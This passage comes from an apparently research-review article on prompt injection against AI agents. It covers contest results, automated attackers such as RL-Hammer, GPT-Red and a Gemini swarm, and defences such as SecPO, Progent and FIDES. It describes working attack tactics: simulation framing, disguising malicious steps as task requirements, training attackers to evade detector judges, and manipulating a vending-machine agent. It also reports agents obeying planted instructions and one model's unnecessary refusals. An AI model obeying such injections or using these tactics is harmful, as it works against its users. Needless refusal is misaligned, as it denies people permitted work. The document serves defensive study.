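The top 50 participants, about a ninth of the total, produced about 88% of the successes, roughly 150 each compared with two or three for everyone else. The top 50 also made about 88% of the attempts, nearly 4,800 each in three weeks. If the same people led both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the rest and differed mostly in persistence. But they may have spent more of their time on harder targets, which would hide an advantage in skill.

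Some attack ideas worked across several scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical payloads that had each succeeded in at least three scenarios. The largest group, which presented the conversation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One contestant wrote every payload in that group, and three of the other groups also came from one person each.

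The type of technique explains much less about which attempts succeed. The team sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as impersonating an authority or claiming urgency. The best strategy succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, and nearly all the others succeeded in 3 to 4%. Knowing the strategies evidently isn't enough, and most of the effort goes into finding a version that suits the model and the scenario.

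Payloads that break the best-defended model can also work on weaker ones, but the reverse rarely happens. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful payloads against all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the others. Payloads that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who practises on a free model therefore learns little about how to break the best-defended ones.

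More capable models aren't necessarily safer. Across the models in the contest, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, larger models did resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a way for users to compare the risks of models they might adopt.

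### Seven experts for 144 hours

Public contests mix experts with beginners. For *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues instead hired seven experienced red teamers through a specialist company. They worked for 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000. They tested a defence that turns outside text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow commands in pictures. They attacked four models with and without this defence, on 42 banking scenarios from AgentDojo, and could see the agent's replies and tool calls.

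They submitted 2,894 strategies, about 20 an hour, and 386 of them succeeded against at least one model. That is one in seven or eight, a much better rate than the contestants achieved. But a strategy counted if it beat only the weakest of the four models, with or without the defence, and it did not have to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues then pooled the 386 strategies and counted the scenarios in which at least one of them worked. Without the defence, the results were:

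| Model | Scenarios broken, out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 14.3% |

Haiku 4.5 looked strong in the Gray Swan contest, where 1.3% of attack attempts against it succeeded. Much of the difference comes from counting successes by scenario instead of by attempt, and some of it comes from the set-up. Haiku tended to put off payments when the instructions were vague, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification.

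The results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are better evidence of how much effort it takes to break a strong model. Seven ready-made attack templates had broken Opus 4.7 in none of 130 AgentDojo scenarios and GPT-5.5 in about 1%. Experts who together spent a few working weeks broke both models, though only in a minority of scenarios. The picture defence made little difference on these two models, which the experts still broke in five and seven scenarios.

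### Is human red teaming close to saturation?

Kurakin and colleagues say that by autumn 2026 human red teaming in the Gray Swan arena was close to saturation, with the best models' scores so near zero that there was little left to measure. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the arena succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

Other results show the same trend. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces figures from a benchmark that The Decoder attributes to Gray Swan (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust version of OpenAI's model, at 3.1% and 20.0%.

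However, the figure of under 1% comes from replaying attacks that people wrote to break older models, so they were in effect static attacks on the new ones. Developers have also had a chance to learn from these attacks, because Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the successful attacks on its own models and on open models.

Replaying attacks can greatly understate what people can do. Contestants who targeted Claude Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, yet it resisted nearly all the replayed payloads. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 payloads worked on it, and contestants had written at least a third of the successful ones against Opus 4.5 itself. Fewer than 2% of the payloads written for other models worked.

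Many of the replayed payloads were also weak. The set contains 344 that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, and attacks that work on vulnerable models rarely work on robust ones. A low attack success rate on such a mixture is still better evidence of robustness than a low rate on a fixed template. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the Microsoft contest on GPT-5 with extended reasoning, about 23% succeeded, whereas template attacks on standard agent benchmarks had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

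The old attacks have almost stopped working, but the seven experts found new ones against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, and Kurakin and colleagues themselves broke recent Gemini models with an automated attacker. A contest on the newest models would be a fairer test, and Dziemian and colleagues say they will try to hold new rounds every quarter.

### Contestants and real attackers

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because contestants could read the whole conversation, see which tools the agent had used and learn exactly which action to aim for. A stranger sending an email usually has to guess all of this. The agent was also certain to read the payload, and a failed attempt had no consequences, whereas in real use it might alert the victim or the provider.

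The targets were also less protected than many products. The organisers asked providers to switch off the filters that normally screen inputs, and they ran most models without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning may help models resist attacks, since replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

In other ways, the contestants had a harder job than real attackers. They had to make the model take one prescribed action, often down to the details of the tool call, and usually had to hide it as well. A thief can settle for any action that pays, and may not mind being discovered once the money is gone. Contestants could write in only one place and had a single turn, so they couldn't follow up on a partial success. They also didn't know which model they were attacking, while a real attacker can often find out, or look for victims who use a weaker one.

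The contest counted an identical payload only once for each model and scenario, but a real attacker who finds one that works can send it to thousands of people. If the victims' assistants are set up alike, the attacker needs 200 attempts for the first success but not for each later one.

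## How far do automated attackers get with more computing power?

Automated attackers can now do much of what the contestants did. They can use extra computing power to make more tries, train before the attack, or run a more capable model to write the payloads. In Google DeepMind's tests in late 2026, an attacker that combined a leading model with 320 tries broke even the most robust model in about a third of scenarios. Attackers built on weaker models, with 150 tries, almost never broke it.

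### Generic search

Researchers borrowed their first automated attackers from work on jailbreaking. GCG tunes tokens placed around the attacker's instruction and requires white-box access to the target. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) only needs to query the target. In TAP, one language model writes several payloads, another scores the target's responses, and the most promising payloads are repeatedly rewritten.

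*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two automated attacks, GCG and TAP, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. GCG examined about 200,000 candidates per run, while TAP examined at most about 100. Even so, TAP, with GPT-5 writing its payloads, succeeded in 45% of tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24% for GCG. Access to the target's internal values helped GCG very little, since it did at least as well with randomly chosen token changes.

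*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains why methods built for jailbreaking work poorly for prompt injection. A jailbreak only has to make the model generally willing to comply, while an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right details. Random changes almost never do that, so the results don't show whether the search is getting closer.

GPT-5 was much harder to break than Qwen3-4B. TAP failed in over 95% of tests on it, often because GPT-5 asked for more details instead of acting. GCG can't run on GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release the model's internal values. Hofer and colleagues instead tried payloads GCG had developed on open models, and fewer than 1% worked. Even payloads chosen because they had worked on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 22 to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models.

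Kurakin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that optimisation-based attacks are less effective on larger and more recent models. That is true of GCG, but its result on GPT-5 shows only that such payloads transfer badly. It doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would resist an attacker with access to its internal values. TAP was also more successful than its low average suggests. When it searched for wording that could be reused across tasks, it succeeded in 4.7% of tests on GPT-5, but repeated runs succeeded at least once in 30% of the scenarios.

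### Training an attacker by trial and error

TAP starts each search with the same attacker model, so what the model learns from failed attacks doesn't carry over to the next search. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, October 2025) used reinforcement learning to turn Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, into an attacker called RL-Hammer.

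The attacker model received no example attacks. On each pass through 310 goals, it wrote eight payloads per goal, and a program checked whether the target had made the intended tool call. Training then made the attacker more likely to write payloads like the ones that had worked. Over 40 passes, it tried about 99,000 payloads.

If all eight payloads fail against a robust target, the attacker has no success to learn from. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against an easy target and a robust one together, and gave partial credit for breaking only one. Some of what worked on the easy target also worked on the robust one.

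Before training, the small model never succeeded against GPT-4o or GPT-5 on 100 test goals from the InjecAgent benchmark. After training, it succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. It reached 92% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77% against Claude Sonnet 4. (The paper's text puts every target at 80% or more, but its own results table has these lower figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.)

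Those rates come from attackers trained against the model they were attacking. The attacker trained on GPT-4o still worked 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1% of the time on GPT-5. InjecAgent is also easy for attackers, because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where agents have many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a user asked for the same goals directly, the agents achieved only 63% and 40% of them, so the attacker got most of what the agents were able to do.

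RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern and repeat it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded it for variety, it changed capitalization or added irrelevant questions but kept the same attack. It was better at learning to evade detectors. A language model judge caught 85% of its payloads at first, but none after the team rewarded RL-Hammer for evading it. The attacks still succeeded in 97% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B. RL-Hammer needs so many queries, however, that a provider may notice them and ban the account.

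### Is the training worth it?

An attacker can also use its computing power on the attack itself, without training. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested this in *AutoPI* with Qwen3.6-35B, an open model of moderate size. Their attacker tries injections from a published catalogue of 132 construction methods, then rewrites the ones that fail using feedback from a judge. The fullest version had up to 529 tries per scenario, and a version that only rewrote a standard payload had up to 601.

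Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other recent attackers, giving each the same total computing power, including any used for training. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B also as the target, the rewriting version of AutoPI had the second-highest attack success rate, behind Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. So training can be worth the computing power it uses, but an untrained attacker that makes many attempts comes close, at least on a target of this kind. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, because they couldn't afford hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attackers.

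AutoPI found the widest variety of working attacks. When each attacker had as many tries as the team's budget allowed, AutoPI found working examples of more than 90% of the techniques in the catalogue, and no other attacker found more than 65%. AutoPI had an advantage because it searches with the same catalogue that the team used for scoring, though the team labelled every attacker's payloads by their text rather than by the attacker's intent.

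Variety matters because a success rate can miss weaknesses that the attacker never tried to exploit. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts each. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't make full use of it.

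### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) described an attacker trained on a far larger scale. The researchers started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

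GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and defenders train against each other. In each exercise, it received a goal, such as stealing data or deleting a directory. It usually also received the user's latest message and the text it could alter, such as a search result, email or file. It could test and revise drafts against the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final payload. It sometimes had access to everything the defender did in response, and it often had access to the probabilities the defender had given to each token.

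GPT-Red earned a reward if its payload worked and followed the rules, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. In a smaller experiment with the same method, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a type of attack, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early versions of the attacker that trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks, as RL-Hammer had. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker look for attacks that worked on each one.

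Wallace and colleagues also compared ways for an attacker to use a fixed number of queries. The same untrained attacker model did better when it saw each result before writing the next payload than when it wrote all the payloads independently, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Jain and colleagues had found the same in much smaller contests.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people, using an internal replica of the Gray Swan arena and GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, which makes the result more impressive.

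The comparison with human attackers was uneven, however, because GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models and could refine each payload on GPT-5.1 before submitting it. The human figure is an average over attacks, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched it with a single payload it had not tested on the target. When GPT-5.5 could also query the target, it did much better than the human average. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from its access to the target rather than its training.

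The 84% is good evidence that GPT-Red beats a typical human attack by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat hundreds of people working on the same scenarios. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest, the typical submission failed, but the contestants together broke every scenario. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may find kinds of attack GPT-Red doesn't consider.

A second comparison isolates the effect of training better, because GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same software. Each tried to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded in harder ones.

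### An attack on a vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products.

GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where it could send messages and watch the agent's tool calls. It had to lower the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, make the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in the simulation, it did all three on the live agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

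The test shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the real system, even if the attacker doesn't know exactly how that system is built. But Vendy is a single agent, and few outsiders would have such a close simulation of their target.

### Using the attacker to train the defender

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust and uses it only internally. It added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. The announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier, and that it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and says the model hadn't simply learned to refuse more requests.

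The 0.05% applies only to direct injections. When GPT-Red planted indirect injections in the arena replica, it succeeded in just under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. Both rates come from an attacker that finished training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, so a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better.

Wallace and colleagues tested how far the robustness extended by keeping some material out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some whole datasets, and all autonomous coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Scoring errors make a perfect result impossible on some tests, but these results are still far worse than one failure in 2,000.

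Outside attacks had similar results. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks that OpenAI replayed from the 2025 arena, but these were static and written for older models. In the Gray Swan figures that Schneier reproduced, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a fifth of cases. OpenAI's method clearly makes a model harder to attack, but it protects much less against attackers who didn't supply the training examples.

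### Google DeepMind's swarm

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues used 16 copies of a general-purpose model as their attacker, without training it for the job. The copies worked in eight teams, shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each copy could test 20 payloads, for a total of 320 per scenario. After each test, it saw the target's response and a score that gave partial credit for a nearly correct tool call.

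The team ran this swarm on 100 scenarios and varied both the attacking and the defending model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
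| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted all the weaker Gemini attackers within 150 queries, but an attacker as strong as itself broke it in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. The last three models in the table, which have openly available weights, resisted the strongest attacker in only 1 to 5% of scenarios within 150 queries and did little better against the weakest one.

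The perfect scores come from only 100 scenarios, so they don't prove that Argon is immune to weaker attackers. A defender that breaks in 3% of scenarios would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. In a separate analysis, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Argon in about 1% of cases.

The swarm became much stronger when it could learn from one scenario to the next. For the main results, Kurakin and colleagues gave it a fixed collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In another test, it started with an empty collection and added to it after each success. With Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in only 5% of scenarios, down from 34% with the fixed collection. A persistent attacker could build up a collection the same way, so the main results may understate what the strongest attacker can do.

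### What the swarm did not have to overcome

The swarm attacked the Gemini models without the safety filters and other defences that Google normally puts around them. A typical payload had to make an assistant record someone's blood pressure when it was supposed to be booking a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals like this to measure whether a model obeys planted text, separately from whether it recognises an action as dangerous. A model that would record the blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password.

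Each test also ended after the model's next turn. A real theft may take several steps, and the agent could detect the problem at any of them. But harmless-looking steps can also add up to an attack, as in the team's ransomware example. The results show that current models don't reliably separate instructions from data, but they don't measure how often a thief would succeed against a Google product.

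One small test, closer to real use, covered 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with the target's normal external defences on, and broke six scenarios (7.5%) with 25 queries for each. On the team's own dataset, without those defences, it had broken the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. The defences, the malicious goals and the smaller number of queries could all have contributed to the drop. An attack from Prompt Siren, a public toolkit, broke only two of the 80 scenarios.

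Hofer and colleagues' low success rates on GPT-5 can be reconciled with the swarm's results. Their attacker and target were both GPT-5, and repeated runs broke 30% of scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it broke 34%. The goals and methods differed, so the close match may be a coincidence. But in both studies, a leading model resisted most individual attempts by an equally capable attacker, and the attacker still broke about a third of the scenarios.

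### Does capability or budget matter more?

A more capable attacking model succeeds much more often with the same number of tries. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Argon as the attacker raised the share of scenarios broken within 150 queries from 27% to 66% when the target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to 13% when the target was Argon. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon checked the shared results more often and moved sooner to the most promising ideas.

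Hofer and colleagues saw a similar effect with TAP when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker. When the attacker could tailor each payload to a single task, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.2 against Qwen3-4B and 1.6 against GPT-5. When it had to find wording that worked across many tasks, the rate rose from 11% to 45% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. Attackers need such reusable wording when they plant text for strangers whose requests they don't know.

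The broadest evidence comes from jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with up to 25 tries per harmful request. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

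Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human attackers may become ineffective as models become more capable than they are. But a target's test score is partly a proxy for its safety training, and four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between ability and resistance to prompt injection in their contest. A model's general ability seems to predict its skill at attacking better than its resistance to attack.

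Extra tries also help. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios with the first 150 queries and in 21 more with the next 170. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 had usually stalled by then. The comparison is loose because the targets and methods differed, but it suggests that a more capable attacker can keep benefiting from extra tries after a weaker one stops making progress.

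RL-Hammer is the best evidence that an attacker's success depends on more than its capability. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it successfully attacked GPT-5, a far more capable model, in 72% of cases. The smaller model needed roughly 99,000 practice payloads to become this good at one task. The benchmark was also narrow, and the target let the attacker keep trying.

A larger computing budget seems to help most when the attacker already succeeds occasionally, because more tries or more training can build on those successes. A weak attacker almost never succeeds against the most robust models, so capability matters more than budget there. Kurakin and colleagues report full-budget results only for their strongest attacker. A fairer test of budget would give a weaker model thousands of queries against Argon.

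For now, the attacker models that anyone can download are among the weaker ones. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. More capable commercial models may refuse to act as attackers. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, it sometimes refused and sometimes wrote payloads that warned the target not to trust them. After the researchers presented the work as a security assessment and adjusted the scoring, these failures fell from about 47% of unsuccessful searches to 23%.

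## How have defences changed since attackers began to adapt?

Developers have responded to adaptive attackers in two main ways. Some train models on strong attacks found by an automated attacker instead of on fixed templates. Others put software around the agent that restricts its actions, so that an attack can fail even if the model follows the injected instructions. In one 2026 study, better training cut the share of scenarios an attacker could break within 800 attempts from 79% to 9%. Action limits have mostly held up in the few adaptive tests so far, but those tests used fairly weak attackers. The limits also often stop agents from finishing legitimate work.

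### Why Meta-SecAlign stayed vulnerable

Meta-SecAlign, one of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025, learns from pairs of answers. Its developers start with an ordinary request and some data, such as an article to summarize, and insert a second request into the data. They pair a secure answer, which the original model writes when nothing has been inserted, with an insecure one that carries out the inserted request. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the secure answer more likely and the insecure one less likely.

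*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identified two faults in this recipe. First, the inserted requests follow simple templates, so the model is never trained against strong attacks. Second, DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and discourages it from drifting too far from that copy. This normally preserves the model's abilities, but Meta-SecAlign makes the comparison on inputs that contain an injection, which the original model tends to obey. The training therefore pulls the model back towards the behaviour it is meant to remove.

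### A better reference

The ideal reference would be a model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. Nobody has such a model, but Chen and colleagues realised that they could work out its answers during training. They make each injected article from a clean one, so they can run the original model on the clean version. The ideal model would give the same response to the injected article, because it would ignore the injection.

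SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization) puts this into the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

- x is the clean input, and x′ is the same input with an injection added.
- y⁺ is the secure answer, and y⁻ is the insecure one.
- π(y | x′) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to the injected input.
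- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the frozen original gives answer y to the clean input.
- β sets how strongly the reference counts (0.1 in these experiments).
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

DPO uses the same formula with x′ in place of x, so the original model also receives the injection. Let a model's preference be the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to give the secure answer than the insecure one. To illustrate the effect of the change, suppose the original model's preference is −20 with the injection and +100 without it, and that training has so far brought the new model's preference to +30 on the injected input.

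DPO compares +30 with −20, so the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the example has less than 1% of its maximum influence on the model. SecPO compares +30 with +100, which gives 0.1 × (−70) = −7, and the example keeps more than 99% of its maximum influence. Switching from DPO to SecPO most increases the influence of examples where the injection had the greatest effect on the original model. In one pair of training runs on the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of insecure answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

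### Practising against a search

To fix the weak templates, Chen and colleagues used adversarial training. For each example, one language model proposed eight injections, the current version of the defended model responded to them, and another model scored how far it had obeyed. The first model used the scores to write eight more, and this continued for 30 rounds, or 240 injections. The team then trained the defended model on the best one. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B. The team reused the injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without running a new search.

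They then attacked Qwen3.6-27B with methods absent from its training, including the automated search from Nasr and colleagues' study. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack succeeded within 800 attempts on AgentDojo and SEP, a benchmark of short text tasks.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | SEP | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign (DPO, template attacks) | 93.7% | 78.8% |
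| DPO, strong attacks | 60.9% | not reported |
| SecPO, strong attacks | 13.3% | 8.8% |

The new loss and the stronger attacks both improved results on SEP, but the new loss contributed more. The model's usefulness barely changed, as it completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks after training, compared with 89.7% before.

The 8.8% represents successful attacks in seven of 80 scenarios. The same search succeeded in nine against GPT-5.5, a far larger commercial model, so the two models are about equally robust on this test. Chen and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the payload generator so that their results would be comparable with the 2025 ones, but by late 2026 it was an old model. SecPO clearly beats Meta-SecAlign, but a current attacker would probably succeed more than 8.8% of the time, given how much Kurakin and colleagues' swarm gained from a more capable model.

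Most of the attacks that still work resemble confidence tricks. The team examined 147 of them and found that the attacker often presented the malicious instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and the project's README file listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a test requirement. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote the insecure code.

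Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved, partly because some of the most resistant commercial models refuse too much. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans based on what they read, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The team attributes much of Opus 5's lower score to unnecessary refusals.

### When more attacks make worse training

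Adversarial training needs a supply of successful attacks, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a bigger supply can be worse. The study ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and the newer PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

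The team then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both. The most successful attack succeeded in 47.5% of scenarios against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 27.5% against the other. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method.

The test is small, with only 40 scenarios. The largest gap is 19 scenarios against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the unprotected model, so the rates are for known weak spots.

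The proposed explanation is that once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using that trick to earn its reward. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. A model trained on thousands of these rewordings learns to resist that trick.

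To test whether attackers keep discovering new techniques, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for attacks from an unrelated source. The score should keep rising if an attacker keeps discovering techniques. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after about the first fifth of the run.

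Their own system, PIPETTE, pays the attacker an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a strange payload that fails scores zero. PIPETTE's attacker reached a score of about 0.6 and collected 8,299 successful attacks, more than either rival. Training on them in the same way reduced the worst result from 27.5% to 20%, and a different training method reduced it to 2.5%. The largest collection produced the strongest defence, which suggests that a large collection does no harm as long as the attacks differ. But the collections also differed in other ways, and He and colleagues call the lack of variety only a likely cause.

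PIPETTE's full training method also teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. Adaptive attackers then broke at most 10% of scenarios on three models, within about 250 tries. But the model that wrote those attacks had only 4 billion parameters, so this test was much easier than SecPO's.

### Limiting what a persuaded agent can do

SecPO trains a model to ignore every instruction in outside text. Chen and colleagues leave aside cases where the user wants the agent to follow such an instruction. For example, Alice might email her assistant a to-do list and then ask it to work through the list. The assistant would need to follow the instructions in that email without following those in every email it reads.

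An action-limiting defence doesn't rely on the model to get this right. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, sits between the agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old rules with the new ones. If a change only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, someone or something has to approve it. The paper's main example resembles Alice's request:

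1. At the start, the rules allow a single action, which is to search for Alice's email with the subject line she gave.
2. The email asks for a summary of her recent mail, posted to her Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes three more permissions: reading mail, looking up her Slack details and posting to Slack. These are additions, so they need approval, and they get it.
3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name. The rules now shrink, without approval, to allow posts to that name only.
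4. The agent reads her 20 latest emails. One, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The rule-writing model may see through this. If it doesn't, and proposes permission to send email, the software recognises an addition and the approver can refuse it.
5. The agent, taken in by the stranger, tries to send the email. No rule allows it, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, as Alice wanted.

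In this example, the injection worked on the model, but Alice lost nothing. The requests for new permissions in steps 2 and 4 both came from emails, so the defence depends on someone treating them differently. Developers can send such requests to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so asking a person would not be much of a burden. If developers approve every request automatically, the protection in step 4 depends on the rule-writing model again.

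CaMeL and FIDES use other mechanisms for the same purpose. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that in CaMeL, a planning model writes a short program from the user's request, and a separate "quarantined" model reads the outside text. The quarantined model can extract a date or a name but can't change the program. This protection can fail when several agents work together, because if one agent passes on text from a poisoned database, the next agent's planner may read it as a request.

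*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Once an agent has read an untrusted email, everything it produces from that context is also labelled untrusted, and the software refuses consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address. Applied strictly, this would prevent an agent from taking any such action after its first email from a stranger. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text where the main model can't read it and uses an isolated model to extract only answers of a fixed form. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

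### Do the limits survive an adaptive attacker?

Researchers first tested action-limiting defences largely against fixed attacks, as they had the filters and trained models that later failed. Shi and colleagues, for example, reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The adaptive-attack study by Nasr and colleagues excluded systems that fix the agent's plan in advance. Progent's developers did test it against some adaptive attacks, and an outside group did the same in June 2026.

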